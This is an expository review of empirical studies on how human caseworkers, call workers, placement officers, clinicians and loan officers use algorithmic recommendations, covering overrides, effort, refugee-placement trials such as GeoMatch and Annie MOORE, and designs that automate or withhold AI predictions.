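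Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, uses records from 2022 to test whether caseworkers managed this. Job seekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so assignment was again close to random.

She measures whether help went to those who needed it by the employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. A higher rate means that the programme places went to people who needed them more. Using Angelova and colleagues' method, she estimates that the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had assigned the same share of people to programmes. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

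Caseworkers who departed from the recommendations more often had lower employment among their job seekers, so higher overall employment did not make up for the worse targeting by need. Their discretion served both of the agency's goals less well than following the algorithm would have.

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommended programme. When the reason was that the job seeker had good prospects, those left to search alone found work more often than a random group would have. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot be the whole explanation and that caseworkers were also pursuing other objectives. This is plausible, but caseworkers can predict better than chance and still predict worse than the algorithm. They may also have chosen the reason after making the decision.

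One of those objectives may have been fairness between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their actual prospects justified, and caseworkers offset this by assigning more natives to them. But natives' employment then fell, while immigrants' employment did not change.

The Fribourg caseworkers shifted their effort towards people who were expected to find work quickly, perhaps because a supervisor would notice if they didn't. Swedish caseworkers had less reason to worry about any one person's progress, because private contractors provided much of the help and each follow-up meeting went to whichever caseworker was available. A caseworker would therefore seldom see how her override had turned out, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Rambjer's evidence does not show how much work caseworkers put into their overrides.

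### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives more direct evidence of whether staff keep paying attention when they have a score. Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and needed a supervisor's approval to turn away the cases the software flagged as most serious. Because of the fault, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low, though usually close to the correct one.

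In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen. The table shows families with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| | Investigated | Offered services after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| Displayed score was right or too high | about 30% | 15% |

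Call workers investigated the families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores, and the investigators more often found that those families needed services. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the flag, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screen displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

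Workers also rejected some scores that were too high, though less consistently. They investigated 66% of all flagged families but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though they had to ask a supervisor if they decided not to investigate. When a displayed score was too high but not among the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing the error.

These results suggest that call workers did not simply approve whatever the screen displayed. They must have used information from the call or from the county's records, which were still correct. But they may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, because a worker who decided from the call and the records without looking at the score would also have investigated families whose scores were too low more often.

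They gave the tool some weight. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families whose correct scores would have triggered the flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The approval rule may explain part of the increase.

The study has no records of time spent, so call workers may have checked less than before and still caught many of the errors. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good at reading the raw records, but the question cannot be answered from their data, which end in December 2017.

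### Did the tool in Colorado redirect attention?

In the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when child protection workers had an algorithm's score. Workers would have added nothing to the score by simply obeying it, but the details of the trial suggest that they did not simply obey it.

The trial took place in a Colorado county, where teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree whether to investigate. They heard an account of the call, looked up the family's history and took notes as they talked. For a random half of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based on past records, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves, and did not use the new allegation.

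Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the rate was nearly the same at every score. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated more families with high scores and fewer with low ones. Yet investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so the increase probably came from the teams making better choices about whom to investigate. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment when the team had the score, although this difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

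Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Teams that could see the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate".

Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. The screen listed a score for every child in the household, which could by itself have prompted a note-taker to mention siblings. Grimon and Mills also trained a model to predict from a discussion's topics whether the team had the score, and it did only slightly better than chance.

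The pattern of benefits fits their explanation better. Nearly all the reduction in harm came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Extra attention should matter most in those cases, but they also involved more harm to begin with, so there was more to prevent.

Discussions did not become measurably shorter, so the trial offers no sign that workers reduced their effort. Grimon and Mills cite a trial of a similar tool at another agency, where discussions became slightly shorter. Shorter discussions could mean that workers thought less or that they spent less time searching records.

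The benefits in Colorado are therefore unlikely to have come from professionals obeying the algorithm. A reasonable but unproven explanation is that the algorithm redirected their attention. The benefits could also be due to chance, since the trial's combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) and the fall in injury admissions alone had a p-value of 0.068.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weaker than their abstract suggests. Because the algorithm never decided a case alone, they had to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

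The Colorado workers probably had more to add than the bail judges because they knew what the caller had just reported. Radiologists likewise became more accurate with the clinical history, which their AI lacked. The Colorado workers could also judge whether a visit would help. A child with a score of 20 may already have an open case, and another investigation might achieve little. If the teams chose families on that basis, they did what the Swedish caseworkers could have done but apparently did not.

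### Testing an agency's own overrides

An agency that assigns cases to staff at random can check its overrides with records it already keeps. The test is simplest where the outcome is visible for everyone, as in an employment office:

1. Calculate how often each caseworker overrides the algorithm.
2. Calculate how many of each caseworker's job seekers, including those for whom she followed the algorithm, are in work six months later.
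3. Compare caseworkers who override often with those who seldom do.

Suppose caseworkers who override 10% of recommendations have 52% of their job seekers in work, and those who override 30% have 50%. The second group makes 20 more overrides per 100 job seekers and has two fewer people in work, so every ten additional overrides result in one fewer person in work. When a decision prevents the agency from observing the outcome, as detention does, the agency needs Angelova and colleagues' method and at least a few staff lenient enough to release people whom others would detain, so that it can see what happens to them.

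To learn whether effort improves overrides, the agency could give staff an extra 20 minutes on a randomly chosen tenth of cases. If outcomes are better in those cases than in the rest, the extra work adds something the algorithm lacks, and the agency can compare the gain with the cost of the staff time.

Comparing caseworkers by how often they override the algorithm can mislead if supervisors give the hardest cases to the best caseworkers, which would make those caseworkers look less capable than their colleagues. Even with random assignment, caseworkers who override often may differ in other ways, such as being less encouraging in meetings. Researchers would then mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the overrides.

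Most agencies also have too few cases per person to evaluate individual staff. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and with that many, chance can move the misconduct rate among a judge's defendants by about 3 percentage points in either direction. That is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. An agency can use such data to evaluate its override policy, but the data are too noisy for ranking its staff.

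Whether a tool appears to help also depends on which outcome is measured. In Colorado, new reports about the same children did not clearly fall, although hospital records suggested less harm. If the county had relied only on its own files, it would probably have concluded that the tool made no difference.

Override records also include only the overrides that people were willing to make. The Kentucky judges in Albright's study became more lenient when a recommendation shielded them from blame, and staff who fear blame may keep their best-founded objections to themselves. Staff who have something to add can also make bad overrides because they put in too little work, so an agency that finds bad overrides should try having staff spend the extra 20 minutes before it takes the decision away from them.

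## Recommendations in refugee resettlement

Giving staff more time helps only if they can use it to learn something. The Swiss officials who decide where refugees will live can learn little more about an applicant, because they work from records and never meet the applicants. They consider an applicant's preferences only for narrow legal reasons, such as close family ties or health needs. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how these officials worked with GeoMatch, an algorithm that recommends where each refugee should live.

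### How the algorithm chooses a place

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), the federal asylum authority, distributes refugees among 26 cantons roughly in proportion to population. Zurich receives about 18% of them and Appenzell Innerrhoden 0.2%. SEM also balances several nationalities across the cantons. A *case* is a refugee or a family that SEM places together. With GeoMatch, placement has four steps:

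1. A separate statistical model for each canton predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend in work there. It uses sex, age, marital status, nationality, native language, the size of the case and the date of arrival.
2. The software averages the predictions for all the adults in a case.
3. It looks for the placement that will do most for total employment within the quotas. Cases arrive one after another, so it simulates future arrivals and holds back scarce places for those likely to need them more.
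4. The officer sees one recommended canton and accepts or overrides it.

The third step makes a recommendation hard to check. Suppose two families arrive one after the other, and two cantons have one place each.

| | Chance of work in canton X | Chance of work in canton Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 50% |
| Family B | 55% | 20% |

If family A arrives first and goes to canton X, family B has to go to canton Y, and on average 0.8 families find work. If A goes to Y and B to X, the average is 1.05. The best recommendation for A is therefore Y, even though A's own chances are better in X. An officer who sent A to X instead would reduce overall employment.

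A radiologist can compare an AI's reading with the scan, but an officer checking a recommended placement would have to estimate how the family would fare in every canton and who else might need each place. Under the acceptance condition, this difficulty gives the officer good reason to accept the recommendation.

### The Swiss trial

Between January 2020 and June 2023, officers entered eligible cases into the placement software, which randomly assigned each to a GeoMatch or control recommendation. The control recommendation was a canton drawn at random from those with places available under the quotas. This approximated SEM's usual practice, which did not consider where someone was likely to find work.

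The two groups had identical but separate quotas, so they never competed for the same places, and GeoMatch could not send more people to cantons with strong labour markets. Any gain therefore had to come from a better match between people and cantons. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which procedure had produced a recommendation.

The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records, which included 2,156 adults. Their average age on arrival was 28, 84% were men, and most came from Afghanistan or Turkey. All the cases were "free", meaning SEM could send them to any canton. Free cases made up about a third of placements in the fast-track asylum procedure.

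| Placed in | Cases | Share of first three years in work, control group | Gain with GeoMatch (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | 2.7 | 0.39 to 5.03 |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |

People in the control group worked 22.3% of the time on average, or about eight months in three years. GeoMatch added about three weeks overall, and about six weeks for people placed in 2022 or 2023. The two groups did equally well in the first year, and the GeoMatch group did better after that. In the 36th month, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of control cases, and GeoMatch raised this share by 5.2 percentage points (1.1 to 9.2).

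The overall result is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.045). When Bansak and colleagues analyse individual adults instead of cases, the gain is 1.95 points and the confidence interval includes zero. They registered their main outcome before receiving any employment data, but had not planned the comparison between years or the measure at 36 months. They also developed GeoMatch, although the outcomes come from official employment records.

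Even a small gain could be worthwhile because the software is cheap to run. Bansak and colleagues estimate that it saves the government about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult over three years, after subtracting an assumed 50 francs in running costs. The running costs include officers' time, which nobody measured, and the estimate leaves out the cost of developing the software.

### Why the first two years showed no gain

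GeoMatch had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 or 2021, which Bansak and colleagues attribute to the pandemic. The models had learned where different people found work in earlier years, but the refugees in the trial mostly found jobs in restaurants, hotels and other services that closures hit hard. The main period of pandemic restrictions covered 81% of the 2020 group's first two years after placement, 28% of the 2021 group's and less than 1% of the later groups'.

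The placement data support this explanation, because they show that the problem was with the predictions, not with officers ignoring them. In both periods, officers followed the recommendations and placed people in the GeoMatch group in cantons near the top of their predicted rankings. Among the better cantons, a higher ranking was associated with more time in work in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2020 and 2021.

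The explanation is still uncertain. The gain was 4.6 points larger in the later period than in the earlier one, but the evidence for a difference is moderate (p = 0.039 with statistical adjustments and 0.070 without). SEM may also have trained the later models partly on data from the pandemic years. It retrained them about every three months, but the outcome they predict takes three years to observe, so the newest complete records in 2022 would have included people who had looked for work during the restrictions.

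That delay also kept GeoMatch from adapting quickly. An officer in spring 2020 knew that restaurants had closed, but the models' data did not show this. Still, she could not have told from the closures alone which canton had become the best one for a particular family. Bansak and colleagues suggest using earlier signs of employment to update future versions faster.

### Did officers check the recommendations?

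Officers placed 96.5% of GeoMatch cases and 97.3% of control cases in the canton they saw on the screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). They therefore accepted a canton chosen at random about as readily as one chosen to improve employment.

Careful officers could have produced these figures, so the figures don't show that officers approved recommendations without checking. When officers explained an override, they often cited family ties, family-reunification rules or medical needs. Random assignment would have spread such needs evenly across the two groups, so an officer who checked every file for them would have overridden about as many recommendations in each. Officers had also screened out cases with known needs before entering the rest into the software. The agreement rate doesn't measure this earlier work, as was also true for the Spanish police officers.

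The figures show that officers were not correcting poor employment matches. Only 8.5% of control cases went to the canton that GeoMatch would have chosen. If officers had overridden even one in ten of the other cases because the match was poor, acceptance in the control group would have been about 9 points lower, far more than the margin of error of about 1.5 points for the difference between the groups.

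This does not show that the officers were neglecting their work. SEM's register did not record education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of Swiss languages, so officers could not have learned these facts by reading the file more carefully. Nor did they have to judge employment prospects under the old procedure, so there was little effort of that kind for a recommendation to replace. The officers also saw a recommended canton but no forecast, so they had no benchmark to worry about missing, whereas the predictions gave the Fribourg employment caseworkers one.

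More information might still have improved placements. Bansak and colleagues cite Swiss research on refugees placed on either side of the German–French language border. Those whose language matched the local one were more than twice as likely to be employed over the first five years. An interviewer could ask about languages and trades, but SEM would have to add interviews to the procedure, give officers time for them, and decide whether its nationality quotas left enough room to use the answers.

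The overrides themselves reduced employment only slightly. Even if every person affected had lost the average benefit of a GeoMatch placement, the overall gain would have fallen by less than 0.1 points. The overrides also let some people live near relatives or get treatment, benefits that the employment figures do not include.

The trial measures the value of better recommendations to officers who accept nearly all of them. It cannot show whether recommendations reduce effort, because officers in both groups saw one in every case, in the same format. If seeing a recommended canton made officers read files less closely, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

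To measure effort, SEM could add a third group in which officers choose a canton without a recommendation. It could then compare, across the groups, the time officers spend on each file, the records they open and the family or medical needs they miss. It should also tell some officers where the recommendation comes from. Officers who know that an algorithm chose the canton to improve employment may trust the recommendation more or less than officers who do not.

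### Annie MOORE and staff discretion

Staff at HIAS, an American resettlement agency, did a lot of placement work that software could take over. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) describes their old routine. Nine agencies met weekly to divide up refugees whom the government had cleared for arrival. HIAS staff then compared each of their cases with about 20 local partners, called affiliates, keeping in mind which ones had housing, English classes, medical support and staff who spoke the family's language.

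Staff had a lot to remember, and they sometimes sent refugees to places that could not meet their needs. Trapp and colleagues examined placements from 2017 and found 38 mismatches between what a family needed and what its affiliate offered, affecting about 12% of cases. Twenty-six of the mismatches involved missing language support. Staff may have overlooked some mismatches and knowingly accepted others because no better place was available.

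In May 2018 HIAS introduced software called Annie MOORE, named after the first immigrant on record at Ellis Island. It predicts each refugee's chance of having a job 90 days after arrival at each affiliate. It then chooses placements for a whole group of families at once to maximise

Σ v_iℓ z_iℓ

where v_iℓ is the expected number of people in family *i* who would find work at affiliate ℓ, and z_iℓ is 1 if the family goes there and 0 if it does not. Each family can go to only one affiliate, which must have room and the right support.

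GeoMatch shows an officer one canton, whereas Annie shows her the whole group as tiles that she can move between affiliates. As she moves a family, the screen updates the expected number of people in work and warns her if the new affiliate lacks support the family needs, which makes the downsides of an override easier to see. She can also place the hardest cases herself, lock them and have the software rearrange the others around them.

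Trapp and colleagues write that Annie has let staff concentrate on cases that need more attention, such as those of people with severe medical conditions. If so, the software has moved effort to where it is more useful instead of just reducing it. But their evaluation measured predicted employment, not how staff spent their time. They estimate that Annie would have raised employment among refugees who arrived in 2017 by 22–38%, depending on the constraints HIAS chose.

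### Knowing how many people will arrive

The first version of Annie placed each weekly group as well as possible without accounting for later arrivals. It therefore tended to fill the best affiliates early in the year, sometimes with people who would have done nearly as well elsewhere. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by assigning each place a value based on the employment that later arrivals would lose if it were already filled.

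In the example of the two families, giving A the place in canton X would lower B's chance of work by 35 points, from 55% to 20%. Subtracting this loss from A's score in X reduces it from 60 to 25, below A's score of 50 in Y. Annie now uses colours to show these adjusted scores. Ahani and colleagues were concerned that unadjusted scores would encourage staff to use up scarce places when they overrode a recommendation. In simulations on HIAS data, the new method achieved over 98% of the predicted employment possible with perfect knowledge of later arrivals, compared with about 90% for the old method.

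Staff can improve these prices because they may have information about future arrivals that the software lacks. In the 2017 fiscal year, arrivals reached only 65% of the approved capacity after the Trump administration restricted resettlement. HIAS expected a worse climate for refugees immediately after the November 2016 election, but the government did not revise the capacities until March. If the software's forecast of arrivals is still too high, it will hold back good places for refugees who never arrive.

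Annie lets staff enter their own forecast. In the simulations, even the late official revision raised predicted employment for 2017 from 95% to 97% of the best possible result, so an accurate earlier forecast might have helped more. A good forecast can improve every remaining placement that year, while an override directly changes only one. Staff may therefore do more good by spending an hour keeping up with resettlement policy than by spending it re-examining individual recommendations.

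Ahani and colleagues tested the software without staff using it and acknowledge that its success will depend on how people use it. Their results do not show how often HIAS staff override Annie or whether the overrides help. A limited search found no study that measures the effort of resettlement staff with or without an algorithm.

### When better predictions on paper mean fewer jobs

The gains reported for Annie are also predictions. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) objects that such evaluations use the same model to choose placements and to judge them. If the model overestimates refugees' chances of finding work in a city, the software sends too many people there, and the evaluation counts jobs they would not have found.

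An algorithm is *counterfactually harmful* to a group of refugees if fewer of them would have found work under its placements than under their actual ones. Once the outcomes are known, this harm is easy to rule out by keeping the placements of everyone who found work and changing only the others. Nobody who moves had a job to lose, so total employment cannot fall.

An agency placing new arrivals does not yet know who will find work. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest changes to past predictions that would have made the software follow this rule. They then train a second model to make similar changes for new groups.

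Lee and colleagues tested the method on invented groups of 100 refugees and ten US states, using predictions that were 60% too high for half the states and 60% too low for the others. For comparison, they took the best possible placements and shuffled a share of them to imitate a less skilled agency. The table shows the percentage of groups that the algorithm harmed.

| Placements shuffled | Biased predictions | Biased predictions with correction | True probabilities |
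|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 0% |
| Half | 41% | 34% | 14% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 6% |

Even an algorithm that knew the true probabilities would have harmed some groups, because some of the original placements turned out well by luck. With biased predictions, the risk of harm was much greater when the algorithm replaced skilled placements than when it replaced random ones. The correction helped only a little, and not at all when the original placements were random.

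In Switzerland, the control placements were random within the quotas, so there was little human skill for GeoMatch to displace. HIAS staff had compared families and affiliates individually, so a badly calibrated algorithm could do more damage there. The simulations do not include staff who can override the algorithm, which Lee and colleagues leave for future research. Staff could prevent some of the harm only if they could tell which predictions were wrong.

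The Swiss trial supports the concern about evaluations based on predictions. An earlier Swiss study of past records predicted that algorithmic placement would raise employment in the third year by 11 percentage points, from 15% to 26%. In the trial, the gain for individual adults in the 36th month was 4.6 points. Bansak and colleagues point out that the earlier study had no nationality quotas, used more information about each person and placed a whole year's arrivals at once.

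GeoMatch's models also predicted a gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the trial found none. Without a control group, SEM could have reported a success for those years. For people placed later, the actual gain of 3.9 points was close to the predicted 3.0. The share of cases in which no adult worked during the three years was also lower, at 34.4% compared with 39.0% in the control group. Comparing group averages can't rule out that some refugees did worse than they would have in another canton.

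### Case managers after arrival

A placement also affects the people who help refugees once they arrive. At Global Refuge, another American agency, case managers help newcomers enrol in English classes, find jobs and learn to use public transport. Agencies have to provide such services within set periods, which is difficult if many families reach the same affiliate at once. Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024) study this problem with data from Global Refuge in *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*.

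Placement officers often try to spread the work across affiliates, though not systematically. An algorithm that considers only employment would ignore this, and officers who accepted its recommendations would stop doing it too. Bansak and colleagues therefore build the workload into the recommendation. One version of their method sends each case to the affiliate with the highest value of

predicted chance of work − price of the place − *k* × cases already waiting

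where *k* determines how much the queue counts. The table compares the agency's actual placements in 2015 with two algorithms. One simulates future arrivals from the previous year's data, while the other is a version of the new method that learns from arrivals during the year.

| | Predicted employment | Places used above capacity | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual placements | 37.3% | 0 | 641 |
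| Algorithm using last year's arrivals | 45.7% | 308 | 527 |
| New method | 44.3% | 239 | 414 |

The new method's predicted employment is 1.4 points lower than the other algorithm's, and its backlog is about a fifth smaller. Both algorithms exceed the affiliates' capacities, while the actual placements do not. The capacity comparison favours the actual placements because Bansak and colleagues set each capacity at the number of people the affiliate received.

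The backlog affects effort because it leaves even a conscientious case manager less time for each family. It could also make the employment predictions too optimistic. The models learn from refugees who arrived when case managers had their usual workloads, and those refugees' chances of finding work may have depended on the case managers' help. The Swiss trial could not detect such an effect because, under the separate quotas, each canton received almost exactly the same share of cases in both groups.

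## Choosing which cases get advice, when and in what form

The Swiss placement officers saw one recommended canton in every case, always in the same format. Their agency could instead have let the software decide some placements without an officer, given officers no recommendation for others, or shown them the predictions behind each recommendation. An organisation can use such choices to affect effort without changing pay or auditing work, because people check some kinds of output more closely than others and cannot neglect cases that the software handles without them.

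### Deciding which cases to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for choosing which cases to automate and what to show people in the rest. It applies to yes-or-no questions and requires the organisation to estimate a single curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person decides correctly when told that the AI's probability of "yes" is x. The AI must be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the cases it rates at 70% are "yes".

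An AI that decides alone answers "yes" when x is above one half and "no" when it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The organisation should therefore automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise give it to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a *sufficient statistic* because once an organisation knows V, it needs no further theory of how people think or how hard they work. If people stop checking whenever the AI gives a confident prediction, they make more mistakes in those cases, and V is lower there. The curve therefore already includes the harm from effort crowd-out.

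The shape of V also determines how precise the displayed probability should be. Suppose people are right 75% of the time when the AI displays 50%, because they check carefully, but only 70% of the time when it displays 30% or 70%, because they relax. An organisation with equal numbers of cases at 30% and 70% would get more decisions right by displaying 50% for all of them. Hiding detail this way can help only if V is not convex. Convexity also determines whether advice can do harm in Chen and colleagues' model. If V is convex, people should see the exact probability in every case they decide.

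The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. A displayed 50% must have the same effect whether it is the AI's own estimate for a case or an average of cases at 30% and 70%. People can adjust their effort to the displayed probability without violating this assumption, but it can fail if the cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people.

### Fact-checkers with an AI

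Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About two thirds of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer. They could also win $20, with a better chance the more accurate they were. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers recorded how long participants took and whether they clicked on a Google link, and asked them whether they had used an outside source.

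In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability every time. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone.

The table applies these results to 1,000 statements in three groups. The accuracy rates come from the experiment, and the group sizes follow from its averages.

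| AI's probability that the statement is true | Statements | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 130 | 99 | 95 |
| 57% | 340 | 194 | 218 |
| 81% | 530 | 429 | 419 |
| Total | 1,000 | 722 | 732 |

If the AI decides the statements at 24% and 81% and people decide those at 57%, 746 answers are right, and people judge only 340 statements.

In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

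| Arrangement | Right decisions | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people see its probability in the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

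Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the work this way, since showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also provides unusually direct evidence that people put in less effort when they see an AI's assessment. When people had to judge every statement, seeing the AI's probability reduced the time they spent by about 8% and the share of statements for which they used outside sources from 69% to 63%. They saved about 7 seconds per statement when the AI's probability was above 75%. When it was between 25% and 75%, they saved only about 1 second, which could be due to chance.

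This drop in effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how often participants would have been right using only information they had found themselves. Showing the AI's probability lowered that figure by 0.1 points overall and by 2.7 points when the AI was fairly sure a statement was false. Accuracy with the AI rose by 3.4 points, so the reduced effort looks more like saved time than moral hazard.

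Participants' overconfidence in their own findings was a bigger problem. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. This explanation remains a guess because the two groups also did different tasks.

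The first-stage curve predicted accuracy under all five arrangements to within 1.6 points. However, it overstated how much people who decide everything would gain from seeing the AI's probability: the predicted gain was 6.2 points and the measured gain 3.5. This is probably partly because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people, so unaided participants did better than the method assumed. An organisation that used the curve to decide whether to buy an AI could have considerably overestimated its value.

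### A better AI leaves less for people to do

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculate the best division of work between people and AI for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. With web search, Sol judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. Under the best division, people would receive 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% under GPT-4o. Their involvement would add 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 2.3 under GPT-4o. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points below Sol alone.

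These forecasts use the old curve and involved no new participants. They may also overstate what people can add. The original participants could search the web while their AI could not, so they could find facts it lacked. Sol can search too, so when it is still unsure, a person with a search engine may not find much more.

When an organisation automates the confident cases, nobody looks at them, even though the AI is wrong about almost one statement in five in the group at 81%. The organisation would need to have people review a random sample of these cases to find out if the AI's probabilities had stopped being accurate. It cannot divide the work this way where the law requires a person to decide every case. In the experiment, that restriction lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

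### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

An organisation that keeps a person in charge of every case can still hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead that person. Computer scientists call this *selective prediction*. They have often estimated its benefits by assuming that people who know the output is hidden decide just as they would if there were no AI.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing, and then chose treatments. Patients could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, some saw all the AI's predictions,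 while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had identified as bad.

When the AI's prediction was bad, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the prediction and 64% when the system withheld it. Withholding bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but it also changed the kinds of mistakes clinicians made. The table shows their errors for 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it.

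| | Missed conditions | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39 | 27 | 66 |
| Bad predictions shown | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| Bad predictions withheld | 46 | 21 | 67 |

When the system withheld its bad predictions, clinicians made about as many errors as they did without AI, but they missed more illnesses and raised fewer false alarms. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. In an emergency, failing to treat heart failure is usually worse than giving a patient an unnecessary diuretic, so the hospital may be worse off than it would be without AI.

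Clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. A possible remedy comes from the fact-checking experiment, where people who received uncertain statements without the AI's individual probabilities were told that 57% of such statements were true. A hospital could similarly display how often patients have pneumonia when the AI gives no prediction.

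Jabbour and colleagues did not report how long clinicians spent on each case, so the missed conditions could reflect less effort, more effort badly used, or neither. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference between those cases and the later ones.

The study probably overstates how much a real system could achieve, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to withhold. Those predictions were right only about 10% of the time. A system that could identify them would do better to reverse them than to hide them, since the reversed predictions would be right about 90% of the time. In practice, a system can usually identify only which predictions are uncertain. Hiding those prevents less harm, because they do less harm than predictions that are nearly always wrong.

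### Showing less detail

Another option is to give advice in every case but make it less precise. Suppose an AI estimates that a loan applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, and that wrongly approving a loan is as bad as wrongly refusing one. If the AI has taken all the relevant facts into account, the lender should approve the loan. A loan officer who gives the AI too little weight might refuse the loan. If she sees only that the estimate is above 50%, she cannot tell this applicant from one at 95%, and she is more likely to approve both.

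*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this idea on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications. Some had no AI, some saw its exact score, and others saw only whether the score was above 30%, 50% or 70%. Under their theory, the best cut-off is the one at which the AI alone would switch from refusal to approval. Here that was 50%, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals were equally bad.

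Participants with the 50% cut-off were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score, which does not look like moral hazard because their decisions improved. When participants could choose, more than half picked a yes-or-no signal or no AI over the full score.

However, the loan specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible use of the AI's score, and the lender could have gained about 6 points more by letting the AI decide alone. A coarse signal is therefore useful here mainly to a lender that has to keep a person in charge.

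Giving only a coarse signal could also do harm where people have good information of their own. An officer who has just learned that an applicant lost his job should refuse him if his score was 55%, but perhaps not if it was 95%. With only the coarse signal, she cannot tell the two cases apart. But among the fact-checkers, who could look things up, replacing exact probabilities with three rounded ones made no measurable difference to accuracy.

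Loan specialists differed widely in how they used the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each specialist's cut-off based on her past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average. This is a prediction from a statistical model, and a lender would need a record of many decisions by each specialist to set these cut-offs.

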